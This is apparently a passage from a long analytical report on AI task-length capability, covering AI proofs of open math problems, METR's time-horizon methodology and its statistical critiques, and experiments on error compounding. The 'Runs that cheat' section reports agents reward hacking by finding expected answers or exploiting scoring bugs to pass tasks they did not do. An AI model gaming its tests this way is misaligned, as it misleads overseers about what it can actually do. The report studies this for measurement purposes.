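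Neglect cannot explain the best results of late 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release. Ninety of these problems appear on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the critical strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis the following month.

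Many people had worked on these problems, but a century of effort does not measure the length of the solution, because most of it may have gone into approaches that could never have worked.

### Short ideas and wide searches

Sometimes the idea that solves a problem is short but hard to find. Suppose a single attempt has a 2% chance of finding it. A system that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, without making any attempt longer. It then only has to recognize a successful one. MathArena's test partly used this approach. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, which raised its scores considerably.

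The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture could well be a find of this sort, since a short calculation confirms it. Some of Astra's August results also needed less sustained work than the age of the problems suggests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, who noted that both Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the existence of non-sofic groups in an ordinary chat, without a harness. Mowshowitz adds that often the only barrier was that nobody had asked a model the right question.

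The October release is harder to explain by wide search. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples; most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation used as equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, too few for thousands of agents.

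This rules out a huge search by many agents, but a single agent can still spend hours trying one short idea after another. The length of any line of thought can't be determined from three hours' worth of computing. The figure is also an average that does not show how the biggest results were produced, and OpenAI says the 7/8 result did not come from its standard procedure.

The papers offer better evidence of length. The proof of the 7/8 result is 199 pages long, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a version of a question that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Here later steps do depend on what earlier ones found, in a chain that runs through several papers. OpenAI has not made clear whether one agent planned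 that chain or people noticed that separate results fitted together.

### Knowledge in place of thought

The time a person spends on a problem includes many steps that an AI never takes. A mathematician who needs a month for a problem may spend three weeks learning a neighboring field and then find that someone there proved the key lemma decades ago. A model that already knows both fields can skip those weeks. METR sees the same thing in software, where agents finish faster than people partly because they need to look up less.

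In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt said that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry, his own field, would mostly search the literature for the statement or something close to it and then add one or two steps of reasoning. Even the 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

The problem with this explanation is that the models had the knowledge before they had the results. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview from August 2026, Litt recalls that in early 2025 models already "knew everything", and that a person who knew so much would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so something besides knowledge must have improved since then. They may have learned to carry a combination of known methods through a long argument, which would support step 2, or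 they may have become better at guessing which methods to combine, which wouldn't support it.

### Failures that stay unpublished

Tao also warned in the spring of 2026 that AI's results in mathematics were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The unreported failures matter for measuring how long a piece of work AI can do, because a time horizon is always tied to a success rate and a published proof doesn't come with one. Willison (2026) noticed that the success rate was missing when OpenAI published its ten August proofs.

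In October OpenAI did publish the number of attempts. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried.

METR's method gives a rough idea of how much the successes alone would exaggerate a model's time horizon. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its odds of success halve each time tasks double in length. At ten times the 50% horizon, the odds are one to ten, a success rate of about 9%. That is also the rate for 372 successes in 4,000 problems. So if each problem would take a person about 1,000 hours, the model's 50% horizon would be about 100 hours, and someone who saw only the successes would overestimate it tenfold. The real problems vary enormously in length, so these figures are only illustrative.

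Even with hidden failures, one finished proof shows that the system can sometimes sustain work of that length, even if it can't do so reliably. Occasional success may be enough in mathematics, where a checker can reject the failures, but it is much less useful in work where people can't tell good output from bad.

Tests with a fixed list of problems avoid the bias. First Proof is a set of research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten right on the second batch in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a fixed list of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so failures will count there too. The Riemann hypothesis offers some of the same protection because people had named it as a test in advance, although Anthropic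 may well have tried other famous problems too.

### Litt's obstacle

Litt has thought carefully about length and has publicly changed his mind about it. In July 2025, in the statement that Willison quoted, he listed long context and long-term planning first among the obstacles to high-quality research by AI. By January 2026 he was calling long tasks the biggest obstacle, in mathematics and everywhere else. He said that models could not do anything that takes a person six months, and that he would not be surprised if they began to do high-quality mathematics once they could handle software projects of that size.

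Burnham, one of the interviewers, pointed out that Litt had also said that models lacked good ideas, which sounds like a different problem. Litt agreed that the two statements were in tension but suggested that they might fit together, because a new technique may amount to a hundred familiar things combined in the right way, and combining them takes time. In his experience, a solution usually comes only after spending months on a problem, though he was not sure that time was the only thing needed.

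In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own, at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) shows that by February Litt expected to lose. He conceded in August, after Astra's ten results. No AI paper had yet met the terms, but he thought one would very soon.

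Litt's explanation to Be Giant bears directly on step 2. Some of the abilities that models had lacked were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because models are so far beyond people in some respects. The models' good work covered a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, whereas he had assumed that an AI able to write one top-level paper could write any of them. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), published in September, includes calculation, combining known techniques and searching huge spaces in that sliver, and excludes theory building and the choice of questions.

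On this account, AI mostly avoided the obstacle. The October figures fit, since a typical result used a few hours' worth of computing, far less than a six-month project would. The Riemann proof fits less well, because it took nearly six weeks and most of its ideas built on earlier ones. But Alpöge chose the direction and Lean caught mistakes, so Claude only had to be reliable enough to prove the next lemma. The proof is therefore strong evidence about what a model can do with a perfect checker and an expert guide, but weaker evidence about how long it can keep a project on course by itself.

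The distinction hardly matters for mathematics, since a proof is equally valid whichever way the system reached it, but it matters a great deal for the rest of the argument. Some AI research resembles mathematics in that the result can be checked directly, for example by testing whether a program runs faster. That kind of check isn't available for a project whose early choices succeed or fail only months later.

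### How to tell the difference

The most direct evidence would be the longest chain of dependent steps in a run. To find it, one could mark every result, failed attempt and decision in an agent's full log, and link each to the earlier ones it relied on. The total number of marks would measure the amount of work, and the longest path through the links would measure its length. When Claude improved the bound on zeta zeros, its agents ran 2,400 commands. The longest chain among them might have been 2,000 commands or 20, and the implications for step 2 would be very different in each case.

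Lean makes part of this easy, because a program can trace which lemmas depend on which. But the trace covers only the finished proof, not the search for it. The length of a chain of lemmas also depends on how the model wrote the proof, as the two versions of the Riemann proof show. Dependencies in the search are more informative, since a decision on the thirtieth day might depend on a failure from the third. Companies have released little information about these. Only ten of the October results come with their prompts and a condensed summary of what the model tried.

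An experiment could address the same question without the logs. A model would get a fixed amount of computing power for a set of hard problems, used either for one long run per problem or for many short runs that each start from nothing. If the short runs solve just as many problems, the connected work added nothing and search explains the success. If the long runs solve problems that the short runs cannot, the model is building on its own earlier work. Repeating the long runs without Lean would show how much of that ability depends on the checker.

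Theory building would be a harder test. A mathematician who develops a theory chooses definitions in the first month and learns much later whether they were right. A kernel can't reject a bad definition, and a wide search or a large memory doesn't show early on which definitions will be useful. If an AI system worked this way for months without an expert to steer it, it would have overcome Litt's obstacle.

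## Tests that measure tasks by human working time

METR's tests provide two kinds of data that the mathematical record lacks. METR counts an agent's failures as well as its successes, and it times skilled people on many of the same tasks. The time horizon it calculates from these data has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to roughly a working week for one of the leading models of late 2026.

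### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR describes its procedure on the page where it publishes the results, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, restate it in statistical terms. It has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with instructions and an automatic way of scoring the result.
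2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks and work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task gets about four attempts. Its human time is the geometric mean of the successful ones, so successes of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
3. Each agent makes six independent attempts at every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR first tries the model on a smaller, separate set of tasks to find a harness that suits it.
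4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's human time. Tasks from a large family of similar ones count for less.
5. METR reads the 50% and 80% time horizons off the curve.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, with the formula

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the agent's results. A higher α means a stronger agent, and a higher β means that its success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

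Using the logarithm of *t* in the formula means assuming that an increase from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds as an increase from ten hours to twenty. This assumption is convenient when the tasks take anywhere from a second to a day.

The people in step 2 start each task without already knowing the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes.

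### A worked example

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length, and to estimate how GPT-5 would do on a task that takes a person eight hours.

1. Between 25 and 137 minutes, human time doubles 2.45 times. Over the same stretch the odds fall from 4 to 1, and their logarithm falls from 1.39 to 0.
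2. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives β, about 0.565. Each doubling in length therefore multiplies the odds by 0.57.
3. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 1.81 doublings beyond 137. The logarithm of the odds there is −0.565 × 1.81, or −1.02.
4. That means odds of 0.36 to 1, which is a 26% chance of success.

The same curve predicts a 9% success rate on a 40-hour task, so a model with a horizon of about two hours should occasionally finish a week's work. The curve also puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend.

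The 26% depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data. If the chance of success instead halved with every additional 137 minutes of human time, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the chance at eight hours would be only 9%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared these two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both kinds gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. The paper treats both horizons as summaries of success on one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

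### From minutes to a working week

METR reported in its first paper on the method, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at seven months, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. But with the new set, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

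A horizon that doubles every 196 days (seven months) grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The same models got different estimates with the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that the new set is better overall.

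The table shows the 50% horizon for models from GPT-4 onward. The first five rows use the January 2026 tasks, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 are higher than the original ones.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
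| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |
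| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not reported |

With Opus 4.6, the test began to run out of difficult tasks. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. In early March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at recent rates of growth.

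When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Mythos's 80% horizon, which depends on shorter tasks, was a little over three hours, still within the reliable range.

METR released a test with longer tasks on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The coverage gives the working week as a round figure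 without a confidence interval, which is probably wide, judging by the intervals for earlier models.

Step 1 of the argument has strong support for software tasks, because the horizon of the best models has grown several hundredfold since 2023, far more than the uncertainty intervals could explain. The current length of the horizon is much less certain.

### Few long tasks

A horizon is easiest to measure when an agent succeeds on many tasks and fails on many others. By early 2026 the best agents were failing on very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably, and never solved the other five. A slightly different choice of tasks could therefore have changed the estimate of its horizon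 considerably.

In March 2026, METR (2026) listed the main sources of error in its estimates. The choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Another source of error is the shape of the logistic curve. If a strong agent fails a few very easy tasks, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their length, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

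If both corrections applied in full to the original GPT-5 figures, the 50% horizon would fall from 137 to 89 minutes and the 80% horizon would rise from 25 to 50 minutes. This would steepen the curve enough to lower the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 26% to about 2%. This is an extreme case, since METR gives these corrections as upper limits, but it shows that the two horizons alone are weak evidence about performance on tasks several times longer.

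Even the software that runs the test affects the results somewhat. METR changed its infrastructure in January 2026 and ran five models on the same tasks in both versions. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in the old version, which suggests that its harness suited them better.

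### Estimated human times

METR lacks usable human timings for many of its tasks, a share Nguyen and Fithian put at 29%, because too few people attempted them or succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst among the longest tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

Even measured times can mislead. METR averages only the successful attempts. If three people try a task and one finishes in four hours, the task counts as four hours long, even though the other two might have needed ten. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizon. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the projects makes tasks look longer, which raises it.

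*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

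The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of two, so is every horizon, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error whose relative size varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out one such possibility, which METR's public data can't rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress would look slower than it is.

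### Runs that cheat

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for it using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. In January 2026 METR also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

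But METR still has to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated. It can count such a run as a failure, because the agent didn't do the task. It can leave the run out, because the agent might have succeeded without cheating. Or it can accept the passing score. Counting these runs as failures generally gives the lowest horizon, and accepting their scores gives the highest.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that came before Astra, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how these runs were counted. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The estimate for a model this strong depends on a few dozen long tasks, so a small number of doubtful runs can change it.

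The low figure of 11 hours seems the most useful for the argument about self-improvement, because a research assistant that games its tests does not do the research, even if it could have done it honestly. But 11 hours may be much too low as an estimate of what Sol could do with better training or supervision.

### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, so that they could estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

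Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement could therefore take an AI from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder. The new curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of this gain in prediction came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curve and the line nearly coincide.

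Nguyen and Fithian also found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If the attempts were independent and succeeded with the probability that METR's kind of curve predicts, they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the combinations of AI and task, but they actually do so in 83%. A 50% success rate on tasks of some length therefore mostly means that the agent can do about half of those tasks, and running it again on one of the others will usually not help. Six runs of one task also provide much less information than one run each of six tasks.

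None of this contradicts the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They also calculate an ability score for each AI from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of which models are better at these tasks and roughly by how much, even where its conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

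Length is a fairly good guide to difficulty for tasks between 30 minutes and a day, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this has to continue for tasks of weeks or months, which makes the chart hard to extend. Difficulty might level off again, in which case horizons would rise sharply with only modest improvements in the models. Or it might increase more steeply with length, and horizons would stall while the models kept improving. A longer set of tasks, such as METR's November one, can show which of these happens if its human times are accurate.

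Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap over another. Benchmark scores and time horizons measure things related to capability, but one of them could rise steadily while the rise in capability speeds up or slows down.

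The objection seems right about capability in general, but it applies less to the time horizon itself, because an hour is a valid unit of human working time. The claim that the 50% horizon on these tasks doubles every 3.6 months is meaningful, and a better measurement could refute it. But it does not imply that AI becomes twice as capable every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores don't solve this problem, since they measure progress in odds of success on METR's tasks, which is also a choice of scale.

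Step 4 of the argument depends on how a longer horizon affects research. Increasing a model's horizon from 20 hours to 40 might double a laboratory's output, or it might change very little because people still have to choose the experiments.

METR claims less than many readers take from its chart. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on research tasks inside AI companies are far shorter than the chart suggests.

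METR also defends the exponential shape of its trend. Its first paper compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which eventually rises even faster, and the exponential fitted much better. Some critics expect an S-shaped curve that levels off. METR answers that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve would level off. This supports the exponential as a description of the past, but many trends that were once exponential later ended.

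### How well extrapolation has worked

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long the horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

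On March 5 she withdrew the forecast as much too low. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She no longer found it very plausible that after ten more months agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She also pointed to agents that had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

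The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, falls between her two forecasts. It is well above her January median, but within the range she allowed for, and well below her March guess. This is only a rough test of her forecasts, because the November tasks differ from the ones she was forecasting. Still, the second forecast may turn out to be the worse of the two. A single surprising result, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, was weak grounds for raising her estimate more than fourfold.

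The choice of starting date alone could have produced any of these numbers. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. METR's three doubling times from January lead to very different results:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
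| Since 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

The middle row is closest to what the press reported for Astra, but nobody could have known in January that it would be. Forecasts for the end of 2027 based on the same three trends would be much further apart.

Extrapolation has also predicted progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one participant in tdo's thread noted that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year and doubted that any model would reach it in time. Mythos was still short of four hours the following spring, so the scenario was too early, though by months rather than many years.

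For step 2, Cotra's doubts about very long tasks may matter more than her forecasts. METR counts only tasks that people can't trivially split up, and Cotra thinks longer tasks are less likely to qualify. Several people could hardly share the debugging of one failing test. A small browser game that takes a day can be divided, but awkwardly, since its rules affect the graphics and the controls. A month of software work usually divides well, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. She allows that a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture might be an exception.

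If Cotra is right, agents don't need a one-year horizon to carry out a one-year project. Once they could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some agents could manage the project by splitting it up and keeping records while others did the pieces, so no single agent would have to remember the whole. The horizon would matter up to a few weeks, and beyond that, how well agents plan and hand over work would matter more. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring very long tasks by how long a large team would need for them, which would leave out the work that people can do in parallel.

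Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole in ways that written tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months, and that planning would be one long task that no one could split.

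## Experiments on how errors build up over long runs

METR's tests show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but they don't show why. Experiments with simple, countable steps are better suited to finding out why, because researchers can set the number of steps and see which one went wrong.

The usual starting point is a short calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. If the agent has to succeed at a rate *s*, the longest task it can manage has this many steps:

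$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest task a model can complete ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that task length can grow exponentially even as the gains per step shrink. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, and so does going from 99.9% to 99.95%. Progress on a single-step benchmark would seem to have stalled. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to reach a gloomier conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula is compatible with both views, because the outcome depends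 on how fast the error rate falls and whether the assumptions hold.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

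The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in METR's data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's original figures for GPT-5, 25 and 137 minutes, give a ratio of 0.18. People also did better on long tasks than Ord's model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

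In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had let the rate change over the course of a task, using a curve that one can write as

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *T* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a *k* of about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for solvers with the same 50% horizon.

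| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The half-life model therefore underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. For GPT-5 on an eight-hour task, the new curve with *k* = 0.6 predicts a 23% chance of success, close to the 26% from METR's logistic curve and well above the 9% from the half-life model's constant failure rate. The new curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates differ widely at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the new curve as on a logistic one.

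A falling failure rate is not enough to show that agents repair their mistakes as they go, or that people do so even better, because a mixture of tasks can also produce it. If some tasks of a given length are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the remaining ones are mostly easy. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, along with a similar one for people, since METR's human data combine stronger and weaker workers. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, which suggests that tasks do differ a lot in difficulty.

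### What repair does to the calculation

Repair matters so much because it lowers the rate of lasting errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the agent has a 50% chance of getting through 693 steps without lasting damage, compared with 69 if it fixed none of its mistakes. If it fixed 99% of them, it would have the same chance of getting through about 6,900 steps.

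Repair can also come from outside the agent, as when Lean rejects a wrong step in a proof. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting instead. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one error per thousand moves would have almost no chance of finishing.

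Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The copy sees a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects several answers for each move and accepts the first one to get three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, all wrong votes agree, and the winner needs a lead of *v* votes, the chance of choosing the right move is

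$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{v}}$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes produces one wrong move in about 970,000, and requiring a lead of four produces one in about 96 million. Over the whole puzzle, increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of a perfect solution from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

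MAKER completed the puzzle without error. It also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often contained mistakes. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those over about 700 tokens.

The method depends on three conditions, all of which held in this experiment. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the current position contained all the information needed to choose the next move, and the model gave the right answer more often than any wrong one. If most copies of a model make the same mistake, voting selects that mistake. Choosing a research direction may well meet none of these conditions.

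### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a long task made of simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall facts, so any failure had to come from execution.

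The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

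Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old errors carried forward could not alone explain the decline. Accuracy might have fallen because the growing conversation made the task harder, or because the model imitated mistakes in its own earlier answers.

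To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When every answer in the history was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers, and it fell more as they inserted more of them, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, showed almost no effect of length over 100 turns but still showed self-conditioning. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully eliminate it.

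In thinking mode, where they reason before each answer, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the conversation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same models, also treats thinking mode as removing the effect of earlier errors.

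This form of self-conditioning is therefore a weakness of models that answer immediately, which the leading agents of late 2026 don't do. But the fix worked because each turn needed only the running total from earlier turns. On a project, an agent can't ignore its earlier conclusions, because the next step depends on them.

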